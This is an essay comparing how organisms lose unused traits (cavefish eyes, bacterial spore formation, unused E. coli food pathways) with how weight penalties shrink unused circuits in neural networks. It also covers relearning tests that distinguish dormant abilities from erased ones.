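# Weight decay and regularization compared with the energy cost of unused traits

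## The comparison between upkeep costs and training penalties

Organisms often lose organs and abilities that they no longer use. Fish that colonise dark caves lose their eyes over many generations, and flightless birds descend from birds that flew. Part of the usual explanation is that tissue takes energy to build and run, so an animal with a useless organ uses energy on it and gets nothing back. Something that looks similar happens in artificial neural networks. Engineers commonly train them with a penalty on the size of their weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and only weights that improve the network's answers get an opposing pull.

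When training stops rewarding an ability that a network has learned, the penalty may destroy the machinery behind it, as energy cost can remove an unused organ, or may only shrink the machinery, so that a little retraining brings the ability back. Biology is of limited help in deciding between these possibilities, because energy cost is only one of the reasons organisms lose traits, and its role is often unproven.

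### How organisms lose unused traits

Relaxed selection occurs when a trait no longer helps its bearer survive or reproduce, so natural selection stops maintaining it. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) collects cases from natural populations. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom, but they still recognise a snake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about three million years, have lost both the resistance and the recognition.

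Under reversed selection, by contrast, the trait now lowers its bearer's reproductive success, so selection tends to remove it. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, separate the two because a merely useless trait can persist for a very long time, while a harmful one should not. Upkeep cost, the energy an organism spends to build and maintain a trait whether or not it uses the trait, makes this distinction less clear. While the trait was useful, its benefit outweighed this cost. When the benefit disappears, the cost remains, so strictly speaking any trait with an upkeep cost comes under reversed selection immediately, though that selection may be too weak to matter.

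A useless trait can disappear in three ways. One is neutral decay, in which mutations that damage the trait keep arising, selection no longer removes them, and some spread through the population by chance. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) gives a formula for how long this takes. In a small population, the probability that a disabling mutation in a given gene has spread to every member by generation t is roughly 1 − e^(−νt), where ν is the mutation rate per generation. If ν is one in 100,000, the probability reaches 63% after 100,000 generations.

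Selection against the upkeep cost can work much faster. The selection coefficient, s, measures its strength as the relative reproductive advantage of one variant over another. If individuals without the useless organ leave 1% more offspring, s is 0.01. In an organism that reproduces by simple copying, the organ-free variant then takes about 1,400 generations to grow from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population.

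The remaining way a trait can decline is as a side effect of selection for another trait, because many genes influence several traits at once (biologists call this pleiotropy). When fruit flies evolve to lay more eggs early in life, they also become worse at surviving starvation and drought. In a laboratory with plenty of food, selection doesn't maintain that resistance, so it declines as early egg-laying increases.

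Neutral mutation and selection can both contribute to the loss of a trait. Culver and colleagues think both have contributed to the loss of eyes and pigment in cave animals, and they complain that most studies test for only one. Showing that a process could have caused these losses in the time available is much easier than showing that it did.

### Costly traits and cheap ones

If upkeep matters, unused traits that take more energy to maintain should disappear faster. Lahti and colleagues predict this, but they concede that field data could not yet test it, because hardly anyone had measured how much energy the traits took and often nobody knew when selection had relaxed.

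Laboratory evolution avoids both problems. In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave (2008) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in spatially uniform environments where swimming was useless. Swimming ability decayed at a rate that depended on the supply of resources. Selection against swimming was most effective where resources were scarce, and better swimmers had lower fitness in those environments. Where resources were richer, swimming ability was unrelated to fitness. The same trait can therefore disappear by selection in one environment and by neutral decay in another.

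The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* shows how long a trait can last when it needs little upkeep. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) studied lines that an earlier experiment had bred for fast learning. In that experiment, females fed for an hour on fly pupae lying on blue or yellow paper. A day later, the experimenters released them, ten at a time, into a T-shaped maze with one colour at each end. They bred four lines from females that had learned promptly and four control lines from mothers picked at random. Ten generations of breeding for fast learning raised the learning score from 23 to 34, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 means no learned preference.

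Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, so faster learning should come at the expense of other traits. Liefting and colleagues compared lifespan, fat reserves, body size, egg number and offspring in fast-learning and control lines, and found no significant difference. (The estimated death rate was 22% higher in the fast learners, but the confidence interval ran from 12% lower to 69% higher.) Twenty-two generations after selection stopped, the fast-learning lines still scored about 17 points above the controls, but 8.5 points below sister lines that had gone through a round of selection every six or seven generations. Liefting and colleagues interpreted the 8.5-point gap as a slow return to baseline caused by a small upkeep cost.

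The evidence that the trait persisted is solid, but the evidence that it declined is weaker. Scores varied too much between generations for a comparison with generation 10, so the decline is inferred from comparing lines within generation 32, with three lines per treatment. The extra rounds of selection may have raised scores in the sister lines while the other lines stayed the same. The cost may also have been larger than it looked, because the wasps in the lifespan test had honey and water, and Hall and Colegrave found in bacteria that a cost can disappear when resources are ample.

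Some unused traits persist even though they use energy. On several Hawaiian islands, male field crickets have lost the wing structures that produce their song, which had been attracting a parasitic fly. Rayner and colleagues report that silent males still make the singing movements, with no reduction in effort after about 50 generations, although the movements use energy. This is probably because the neurons that control the movements also serve other behaviours, which a mutation disabling those neurons would impair. Loss can also stop partway, when selection has reduced a trait to a vestige that uses too little energy for selection to act on.

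### What training does to a weight

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each weight sets how strongly one neuron's output affects the next. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples, and the gradient for each weight is the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and it may scale each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. After many thousands of steps, groups of weights and neurons come to carry out identifiable computations together. Each such group is called a circuit, and it is the closest thing a network has to an organ.

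Penalties on weights come in three common forms:

- An L2 penalty adds to the loss a term that grows with the sum of the squared weights, and its gradient passes through the optimizer with the rest.
- An L1 penalty adds a term that grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes small weights all the way to zero.
- Decoupled weight decay, which the optimizer AdamW applies, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, separately from the gradient.

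### The proposed mapping

The comparison matches a trait's fitness benefit with the loss gradient that maintains a circuit, upkeep cost with the training penalty, and mutation with the random noise in gradient steps. It is a hypothesis, and some parts are much better supported than others.

Benefit and gradient make the best-supported pair. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a stripped-down form of evolution acting on a single network. At each step, every weight x receives a random mutation with variance σ². If the loss U falls, the mutation stays. If the loss rises by ΔU, the mutation stays with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict selection is. For small mutations, Whitelam and colleagues proved that the weights follow

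dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂x + noise,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random jitter of variance σ². Blind mutation and selection thus move the weights, on average, just as a calculated gradient would. The result holds for one network at a time. Whitelam and colleagues say themselves that richer schemes, with interacting populations or mutations that rewire the network, don't reduce to simple gradient descent, and real evolution is richer still.

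The same proof can accommodate upkeep costs, though Whitelam and colleagues don't discuss them. The loss U can be any fixed function of the weights, so it can include an L1 or L2 penalty, just as fitness includes energy cost. (Decoupled weight decay fits less neatly because it acts outside the loss.) The timing is also similar. The penalty applies from the first step of training, just as an animal spends energy on its eyes while it still uses them, and in both cases the cost dominates only when the opposing benefit disappears.

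The upkeep of a tissue depends on how much energy it consumes, whereas a weight penalty depends on how large the weights are, regardless of how much work the circuit does. Replacing one connection of strength 1 with ten parallel connections of strength 0.1 leaves the combined effect unchanged but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1. Spreading a circuit's effect across more connections can therefore reduce its L2 penalty. The L1 penalty stays the same because the sum of absolute values is still 1.

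Mutation and gradient noise are the weakest match. In the equation above, a weight with no effect on the loss has no gradient but still receives the jitter, so it wanders at random, much as an unused gene accumulates mutations. In ordinary training, however, the noise comes from calculating each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so a weight that doesn't affect the loss on any example has a gradient of zero in every batch. A completely idle circuit therefore has no equivalent of neutral decay, and the penalty may be the only force acting on it. Most unused circuits probably share some weights with circuits still in use, and further training can damage them through those shared weights, which resembles the side-effect route in biology.

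### Telling dormant from erased

An ability that no longer shows in behaviour may still be present. The rainforest butterfly *Bicyclus sanaos* descends from savannah butterflies that grew different wing patterns in the wet and dry seasons, depending on the temperature during development. Its ancestors left the savannah about ten million years ago. In *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly*, Oostra, Brakefield and colleagues (2014) collected stock from a Nigerian forest where the monthly average temperature stays between 25 and 28°C, and raised caterpillars at 19, 23 and 27°C. Eyespot size on the wings still changed with temperature, but the abdomen's share of body mass, which a savannah relative also adjusts to temperature, no longer did. The wing response may not have been unused for the whole ten million years, since individuals with small, dry-season-like eyespots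 occasionally appear in the forest.

Experimenters can run a relearning test on a network by retraining it briefly on a lost ability and measuring how fast the ability returns. Hermann Ebbinghaus did much the same with his own memory in the nineteenth century, when he measured how much time he saved in relearning lists he had forgotten. Because some abilities are easy to learn from scratch, experimenters compare the network's speed with that of a never-trained baseline, a comparable network that never learned the ability. An ability absent from behaviour is dormant if the network regains it faster than the baseline would learn it, and erased if not. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues apply the same standard to image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*, where the baseline is a model retrained from scratch without the relevant examples.

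In an invented example, a network that could once multiply three-digit numbers gets only 1% of the answers right after further training under a penalty. A comparable network that never saw multiplication needs 1,000 training steps to reach 90%. If the original network reaches 90% in 50 steps, the ability was dormant, and if it needs 1,000, the ability was erased. At 700 steps the ability still counts as dormant, but most of the head start is gone, so it is also worth reporting the original network's time divided by the comparison network's (here 0.05, 1 or 0.7). *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of methods for removing what a model has learned, describes a similar measure called the Anamnesis Index. Values near 1 indicate effective removal, and much lower values mean that information remains.

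The baseline matters because a model can retain abilities that its outputs don't show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and a baseline model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the baseline's outputs on text in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean afterwards, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had learned to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the baseline's speed, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from its old weights.

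Sometimes an ability stays hidden because a second set of weights suppresses it. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* deals with animals that learn to fear a cue, lose the fear when the cue stops predicting harm, and later show it again without new training. In the model, animals lose the fear by acquiring negative weights that cancel the positive ones. The fear returns if only the negative weights shrink, but not if all weights shrink by a fixed fraction per trial. Standard penalties on networks treat positive and negative weights alike, but an old circuit and its suppressor may differ in size or in how much the gradient supports them, so a penalty could in principle wear away the suppressor first.

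Although fast relearning shows that some knowledge survived, slow relearning doesn't show that all of it was lost. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, studied linear networks, the simplest kind, that had learned a set of associations and then forgotten them. When random noise had caused the forgetting, relearning some of the associations improved the others as well, but when the weights had decayed towards zero, it made the others worse. But uniform decay destroys no information in such a network. If every weight has shrunk to a tenth of its size, multiplying them all by ten restores every association exactly. A tester who retrained the network on half the associations and checked the other half could easily conclude, wrongly, that the knowledge was gone.

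## Cavefish that lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, is a small freshwater fish with two forms. Surface fish have ordinary eyes and live in rivers in Mexico and southern Texas. Cavefish are pale and eyeless and live in more than 30 caves in northeastern Mexico. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* (Policarpo, Legendre and colleagues, 2024) reports that most recent studies date their arrival there to between 20,000 and 200,000 years ago. Biologists can measure how much energy surface fish use to maintain their eyes. They can also test how much of the ability to grow eyes cavefish have kept, using transplants and, because the two forms still interbreed, crosses.

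### What vision costs

Biologists had long suspected that cavefish lost their eyes because eyes use too much energy, but nobody had measured how much. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated it from the oxygen that tissue consumes as it burns fuel. They removed eyes and brains from the fish and kept the organs alive with artificial blood. They then compared the oxygen demand of the visual system in sighted fish and blind cavefish, including both the eyes and the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain that processes signals from the eyes.

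In a sighted fish weighing 1 gram, vision took 15% of resting metabolism, the energy an animal uses when it is inactive. At 8.5 grams the share was 5%, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body. The larger fish probably still uses more energy on vision. If resting metabolism grows with the three-quarter power of body mass, a common rule of thumb for animals, the larger fish uses about five times as much energy in total and about 1.7 times as much on vision.

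For a hungry fish, though, the share of energy saved matters more. At rest, a 1-gram fish that uses 15% less energy can live about 18% longer on the same reserves, while the larger fish, using 5% less, can live only about 5% longer. Selection against eyes should therefore be strongest in young fish. Where food is plentiful, a sighted fish can eat a little more, and the extra energy use may not affect how many offspring it leaves, as with swimming in Hall and Colegrave's bacteria.

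No plants grow in the dark, and cavefish probably live mostly on bat droppings and organic waste washed in during the rainy season, according to Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes*. But few studies have measured the food supply directly. Charles Breder, who spent more time than most watching these fish in their caves, doubted they were short of food. Culver and colleagues reply that conditions may have changed since the fish arrived, and that darkness makes any food harder to find.

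In constant darkness, surface fish still raise their metabolism during what would be daytime, but cavefish don't, which also saves them energy. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2014) reports that this difference saved cavefish 27% of their energy when both forms swam at the same speed, each under its natural light conditions.

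### Whether the cost drove the loss

William Jeffery, a biologist at the University of Maryland who studies the same species, praised the 2015 measurements. But he told Owen (2015), in *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution*, that they confirmed the energy explanation was feasible without providing compelling evidence for it. He told Milius that he would have expected a larger cost if energy were a key driver. Moran's team was surprised that the cost was so high, and Lund University's *Large eyes come at a high cost* describes it as much higher than expected.

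Evolution depends on how many more offspring a fish leaves because it saves this energy, and the oxygen measurements don't show that. Culver and colleagues cite a genetic analysis in which variants that cause blindness need a selection coefficient of about 0.01 to take over a cave population. They also describe a model with sighted fish entering from outside, in which selection predominates only if the coefficient is more than 48 times the immigration rate. At 0.01, that means fewer than about one newcomer per 4,800 fish in each generation. A 15% saving in a young, hungry fish could plausibly produce a 1% reproductive advantage, but this is a guess.

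Jeffery also took it as a sign of several factors at work that about a dozen eye genes are mutated in cavefish and that the mutated genes differ between caves. This objection seems weaker than his point about feasibility. Energy saving would favour any mutation that shrinks the eye, whichever gene it affects, so a single pressure could easily leave different mutations in different caves.

The main rival account is that eyes disappeared as a side effect of genes that improve other senses. Much of the evidence concerns *sonic hedgehog*, a gene that helps to lay out the embryo's head. Cavefish embryos make more of its protein along the midline than surface fish do. National Geographic's *Eyes, Part Two* describes how Jeffery and his colleagues boosted the protein in surface fish. The fish developed smaller eyes, and their lenses set off the same degeneration as in cavefish. Changing the gene's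 activity early in development also alters the number of taste buds and the size of the jaw. If extra taste buds help a fish to feed in the dark, selection could favour more of the protein, and eyes would shrink even if maintaining them took no energy.

Cavefish also tend to swim towards vibrating objects, which helps them catch prey in the dark. They detect the vibrations with sensory organs in the skin, some of which lie where a surface fish has its eye. In hybrids of cavefish and surface fish, this behaviour, the number of these organs and eye size are correlated, and the genetic variants that affect all three are clustered in two places in the genome. Culver and colleagues caution that neighbouring genes with separate effects could produce the same pattern. They add that nobody has shown that cavefish naturally make enough hedgehog protein to cause the changes seen in experiments.

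Evidence from very young fish counts against the side-effect account. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) confirmed in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae* that cavefish fry catch prey in the dark better than surface fry. But among second-generation hybrids, fry with smaller eyes had no advantage, and experiments removing the lenses of surface fry indicated that eye loss was not the main source of the skill. The fish were in their first month, so side effects could still matter for senses that develop later.

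Moran told Owen that evolution often involves several processes, and that the evidence pointed to both energy saving and gene side effects as major drivers. This is more cautious than his comment in Lund University's statement, where he attributed the loss to energy cost "without a doubt", and it fits the evidence better. Nicolas Rohner, a physiologist at the University of Münster, told Knowable Magazine that most researchers now think losing unneeded eyes must bring some advantage.

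### How much of the eye survives

Every cavefish embryo starts to build an eye, forming a lens and an optic cup, the structure that becomes the retina. Then the lens cells begin to die, about 24 hours after fertilisation according to Knowable Magazine, or at 40 to 42 hours according to *Lens apoptosis in the Astyanax blind cavefish*. The retina keeps producing new cells, but they die as well. After about five days the light-sensing tissue is dying too, and skin and connective tissue later grow over what remains.

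Cavefish build an eye and then destroy it, which looks wasteful, so any important energy saving probably comes from not having to maintain the eye rather than from not building it. Misty Riddle, a developmental biologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, suggests that the waste may be unavoidable because the eye and the brain develop together at first. A mutation that stopped the eye from starting could also harm the brain. According to *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, every cave vertebrate that biologists have examined as an embryo, including the blind cave salamander *Proteus*, begins with a normal eye.

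In 2000, Yamamoto and Jeffery transplanted lenses between surface fish and cavefish embryos to test how much of the cavefish eye could still develop. With a surface fish lens, the cavefish eye grew and formed a retina with rod cells, the receptors for dim light. With a cavefish lens, the surface fish's eye stayed small and underdeveloped. The transplant supplied only a lens, and the cavefish's own cells and genes built the rest of the eye, so most of its genetic instructions for an eye must still have worked.

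An eye with the right parts may still not see. Richard Borowsky of New York University tested sight itself in 2008, by crossing blind fish from different caves. He held each young fish still in a thick goo, moved a ring of dark and light stripes around it, and watched whether its eyes followed. Milius, in *Seeing Again*, gives the results for two of the crosses:

| Parents | Distance between caves | Offspring that could see |
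|---|---|---|
| Molino × Tinaja | about 100 km | 39% |
| Tinaja × Curva | nearby | none |

This happens because a fish inherits one copy of each gene from each parent. If the Molino parent carries a faulty copy of one eye gene and the Tinaja parent a faulty copy of another, their offspring can have a working copy of both. Borowsky had earlier located eye genes at twelve places in the genome of one cave population. He estimated that each lineage had lost its eyes through changes at three or four such places, according to National Geographic's *Cross-breeding restores sight to blind cavefish*.

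Later genetic data fit his results well. Policarpo and colleagues tracked twelve disabling mutations across eleven caves. All seven found in Curva also occur in Tinaja, but Molino and Tinaja share only one. The match is only suggestive, because some of the twelve mutations affect pigment or the body clock, and the others may not be what makes these fish blind.

Crossing can't repair a gene that is faulty in both parents. Molino fish and fish from another cave, Pachón, are both albino because of mutations in the same pigment gene, *oca2*, and their offspring are albino too, as *Development of the Astyanax mexicanus circadian clock and non-visual light responses* notes. Crossing also restored sight only partly, since the hybrids' eyes were smaller than those of surface fish and hybrids between caves typically went blind as they grew.

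By the standard used for networks, vision in these fish is closer to dormant than erased. The equivalent of a never-trained network would be a fish lineage that never had eyes. Nobody can test one, but it couldn't evolve sight in one generation. But both experiments introduced a working part from outside, so they show that most of the machinery for sight survives, not that a blind population could recover sight by itself.

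The Caballo Moro cave is close to a natural test of whether cavefish regain their eyes when light returns. Part of its roof collapsed thousands of years ago, and sunlight now reaches one stretch of an 80-metre pool. Fish with fully working eyes live in the light, and eyeless fish live in the dark a few metres away. In Discover Wildlife's *When a mountain collapsed in Mexico, light fell upon an underground lake*, Rohner says the sighted fish are otherwise more like cavefish in both genes and behaviour. Their working eye genes came from surface fish rather than new mutations. Mexico News Daily's *Sighted and blind fish share the same cave in Tamaulipas* reports that surface fish entered the cave roughly 3,300 to 4,300 generations ago and interbred with the blind population.

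### Broken genes and silenced genes

The mixed population at Caballo Moro helped geneticists find one of the genes involved in eye loss. By comparing the DNA of its sighted and eyeless fish, the researchers narrowed thousands of differences to 203 mutations in 41 genes, and one lens gene, *Cx50*, stood out. In *Long-term hybridization in a karst window reveals the genetic basis*, Kellermeyer, Seidel and colleagues (2024) disabled this gene in surface fish, and the fish had small or missing eyes as early as 48 hours after fertilisation. A mutation in the same gene gave mice cataracts and smaller eyes. This agrees with the transplant results, which also traced the failure to the lens.

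Other genes seem to be intact but inactive. Cells can switch off a gene without changing its sequence by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups. In *How the Blind Cavefish Lost Its Sight*, McMurray (2021) reports that this process silences dozens of eye development genes in cavefish. McMurray concluded that no mutated gene caused the blindness, but the *Cx50* work has since contradicted this. Cavefish embryos also make less use of *rx3*, a gene that gives eye cells their identity. If the silencing stopped, a silenced gene could work again without the repair or replacement that a broken gene needs.

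Few of the vision genes are completely disabled. The reference genome for the Pachón cavefish has one disabled gene among 85 vision genes. Policarpo and colleagues searched the genomes of 47 fish from four caves and found disabling mutations in only four vision genes. None of these mutations had spread to every fish in a population. They also found two larger deletions that affect light-sensing proteins outside ordinary vision. Their count includes only mutations that clearly disable a gene, for example by cutting its protein short. More than four vision genes may work badly, because the count excludes subtler changes to proteins and changes in how active a gene is.

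Cavefish that have spent longer underground have more broken light-related genes. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* compares 88 of these genes in an old group of North American cavefish and their surface relatives. At most 3% of the genes are broken in the surface species, and significantly more are broken in the blind species. *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates* reports that burrowing mammals that have lived underground much longer have several vision genes that each carry many disabling mutations.

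Saving energy can explain why the eye disappears long before its genes do. Once the eye has degenerated, the fish has saved nearly all the energy it can, because copying an unused gene takes almost none. Selection for saving energy then has little effect on the remaining eye genes, and those with no other function can decay slowly through neutral mutation. A penalty on weights, by contrast, keeps shrinking an unused circuit after it has stopped affecting the network's answers, because a network's weights both store its instructions and carry them out.

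## Bacteria that lost the ability to form spores

Some bacteria survive starvation by turning into spores, tough capsules with almost no metabolism that withstand heat, radiation and the vacuum of space. Biologists usually study this in *Bacillus subtilis*. Its ancestors probably evolved the ability to form spores nearly three billion years ago, and many of their other descendants have lost it, including the families that contain *Staphylococcus* and *Lactobacillus*.

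Biologists can estimate a bacterium's energy use almost molecule by molecule and follow tens of thousands of generations in a laboratory. They can therefore study how small an energy saving can be before selection stops acting on it, which would be very hard to do with cavefish.

### The price of a spore

Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, counted the energy needed for sporulation in molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Making one spore takes about 2.4 billion ATP. Reviving it when food returns takes another 6.8 billion, mostly to rebuild the proteins of an active cell. The full cycle takes about 9.2 billion ATP, or roughly 10% of the 94 billion that a growing cell uses in one generation. For comparison, vision took 15% of resting metabolism in a small surface fish. About 80% of the figure for forming a spore is the energy value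 of raw materials that the cell could have used for growth.

Forming a spore can still save energy for a starving cell. A cell that stays active without growing uses about 1.2 billion ATP an hour on maintenance, so in under eight hours it uses more energy than the spore cycle requires. If the cell can cut its maintenance tenfold, it takes about three days to reach that point.

Where food never runs out, cells typically leave the spore genes switched off and make no proteins from them, so the genes use energy only when their DNA is copied at each division. About a fifth of the genes in *B. subtilis* take part in sporulation or are active during it, and copying them takes about 72 million ATP, less than 0.1% of the cell's energy budget. A spore programme therefore uses very little energy until the cell runs it, whereas an eye uses energy even in the dark. A penalty on weights is closer to the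 eye's energy use because it also applies to idle weights.

### When selection can act on an unused gene

Karakoç and colleagues asked whether copying DNA takes enough energy for selection to remove unused spore genes. They estimated that copying one base, or letter of DNA, takes about 50 ATP. Dividing this by the cell's energy budget gives a selection coefficient of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a mutation that deletes one base, and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one that deletes 1,000 bases, the length of a typical bacterial gene.

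Selection can act on such a small advantage only if the effective population size, Nₑ, is large enough. Nₑ is the size of an idealised population, in which every member has the same chance of leaving offspring, that would undergo as much random change as the real one. It is usually far smaller than the number of individuals alive. Chance differences in who reproduces outweigh a tiny advantage in a small population but mostly average out in a very large one.

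A neutral mutation that has just arisen in one cell has a probability of 1/Nₑ of eventually spreading to the whole population. For a deletion with advantage s, the probability is higher by a factor of 2Nₑs/(1 − e^(−2Nₑs)). Deletions also arise less often than substitutions, in which one base replaces another. Karakoç and colleagues combined the two effects to compare how fast beneficial deletions and neutral substitutions spread through the population:

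deletions / substitutions = [2Nₑs / (1 − e^(−2Nₑs))] × (U_del / U_sub)

Here U_del is the deletion rate, 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per site per generation, and U_sub is the substitution rate, 3.35 × 10⁻¹⁰. If deletions bring no advantage, the first factor is 1 and the ratio is 0.36, so substitutions accumulate almost three times as fast. The two rates are equal when 2Nₑs is about 2.6, and above that deletions win. (The 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ seems to include insertions. Karakoç and colleagues also estimate a rate for deletions alone, 6.0 × 10⁻¹¹, which would raise the threshold to about 5.6.)

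Published estimates of Nₑ for *Bacillus* are 61 million and 322 million, at which a deletion passes the 2.6 threshold at about 40 and 8 bases respectively. Karakoç and colleagues put the crossover at about 1,000 bases because their final calculation also multiplies the ratio by the share of deletions that have a given size, and large deletions are rare. At 1,000 bases, 2Nₑs is about 65 with the lower estimate of Nₑ and 340 with the higher one, so deletions of that size outpace substitutions if they make up more than about 4% or 0.8% of all deletions, respectively. The exact crossover therefore depends on how often large deletions happen, and the experiments that measured this did not capture every possible size.

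Still, the comparison is biased against deletions because it compares deletions of a single size with substitutions of every kind. Many substitutions leave a gene working, but losing 1,000 bases usually destroys it. The conclusion that selection can remove whole unused genes from large bacterial populations looks fairly safe.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to small populations. Even ignoring how rare large deletions are, 2Nₑs reaches the 2.6 threshold for a 1,000-base deletion only if Nₑ is at least 2.4 million. With an Nₑ of 10,000, 2Nₑs would be about 0.01, and the deletion would spread or vanish by chance. An animal also has a far larger energy budget than a bacterium, so losing one gene saves an even smaller fraction of it. This helps explain why cavefish still carry their unused eye genes, while a bacterium may lose unused genes altogether.

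The process is slow even in bacteria. A variant with an advantage of 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 26 million generations to grow from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population, or about 3,000 years at one division an hour.

### Why the route matters for recovery

A single substitution that disables a spore gene can reverse. Only one of the three possible replacements restores the original base, so at the rate above, the reversal happens in roughly one cell in ten billion per generation. A dense laboratory culture can contain that many cells, and if spores have become useful again, selection will favour a cell that can make them. Recovery becomes much less likely as disabling substitutions accumulate, because a cell with ten of them needs ten repairs.

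A reversal like this can't restore a deleted gene, because all 1,000 of its bases are missing. For practical purposes, the population can regain the gene only by acquiring a copy from another bacterium. The rest of the spore machinery may be intact, as most of a cavefish's eye genes are, but the population can't use it without that copy.

How easily bacteria can regain sporulation depends partly on why they lost it. Neutral decay mostly leaves the damaged genes in place, at least at first. If a population lost sporulation through one substitution, the ability is dormant and a single mutation could restore it, whereas a bacterium without spore-forming ancestors would have to evolve it from scratch. Selection for DNA that takes less energy removes the genes themselves, which brings the ability closer to being erased.

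### Spore loss in the laboratory

Shoemaker and Lennon (2018), in *Evolution with a seed bank*, describe an experiment that kept five populations of *B. subtilis* for 6,000 generations in a rich medium, where spores were of no use. Sporulation decayed in all five. Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007), in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*, used simulations and regression to work out why. Neutral mutation alone was enough to explain the loss in four populations, and they found evidence in only one that selection had contributed.

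A modest selective advantage could still have contributed to the loss in the other four populations. About 5% of the genome, or some 210,000 bases, is devoted to sporulation. At the ordinary substitution rate, a lineage acquires one change in that DNA about every 14,000 generations, and not every change is harmful. So neutral loss in most of the populations within 6,000 generations probably required either a raised mutation rate or a larger set of vulnerable genes.

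The energy used to copy DNA can't explain any selection in these flasks. Even a mutant that dropped every gene active in sporulation at once would save less than 0.1% of its energy budget, and would need about 18,000 generations to go from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population. The formula describes what can happen in nature over millions of generations, so the neutral result in four populations and the selected loss in the fifth are not evidence for or against it.

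A cell loses much more by making a spore at the wrong moment. A spore takes 8 to 10 hours to form, while a growing cell can divide every hour or less. If food returns just after a cell has committed to making a spore, a neighbour that divides once an hour will have 256 descendants after eight hours, the earliest the spore could be finished. Selection against this waste can be very fast. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, moved replicate cultures to fresh medium 11 times. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling in parallel across the replicates. The phosphorelay is the chain of signalling proteins that controls whether a cell starts a spore, so at least part of the change was in this control rather than in the machinery that builds the spore.

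*Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* reports a different result for a wild strain from an animal gut. The strain kept its ability to form spores while growing in rich medium, and a single substitution affecting regulation changed how readily it did so. A population that forms spores less readily but still has working spore genes should recover far more easily than one that has lost those genes.

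As with swimming in Hall and Colegrave's bacteria, the cause of a loss can depend on the environment. In *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis*, Maughan, Callicotte and colleagues studied the ability to grow on a minimal medium, which supplies few ready-made nutrients. This ability also declined in the long *Bacillus* experiment. They attributed its loss to selection in one environment but could not determine the cause in the other.

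### Unused food pathways in E. coli

The longest-running test of these explanations began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* on a medium with glucose as the only usable food. Each day the experimenters move 1% of each culture to a fresh flask, which allows between six and seven generations. *E. coli* can live on many other foods, so the populations carry pathways that have had little or no use since the experiment began.

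Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested the populations after 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 generations. Each well of the test plates held a different food and a dye that changes as the bacteria respire, and 64 of the foods were informative. Cooper found that the twelve populations had declined as a group on 9 foods at generation 2,000 and on 16 at both 10,000 and 20,000.

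Most of the decline therefore came early, when the populations were also adapting fastest to glucose. Neutral decay should proceed at a steady rate and affect different pathways in different populations. It should also be much faster in populations with higher mutation rates. Three of the twelve had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, but they had not lost significantly more than the rest (p = 0.199). Cooper concluded that the losses were mainly side effects of mutations that improved growth on glucose.

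The experiment doesn't show that organisms drop unused functions to redirect the energy those functions use, although Wong presented this result as support for that theory in *Use It or Lose It* (*Scientific American*). A mutation can improve growth on glucose and damage another pathway without saving any energy.

The clearest case of selected loss is the ability to use the sugar ribose, which all twelve populations lost within 2,000 generations through deletions of some or all of the ribose genes. A mobile piece of DNA beside the genes made these deletions unusually common, at about 5 per 100,000 cells per generation, and mutants without the genes were 1 to 2% fitter on glucose. That advantage is thousands of times too large to come from copying less DNA. By the *Bacillus* figures, a 10,000-base deletion would save only about 0.0005% of the cell's budget. The advantage may have come from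 no longer making the ribose proteins, but the competition experiments measured only its size.

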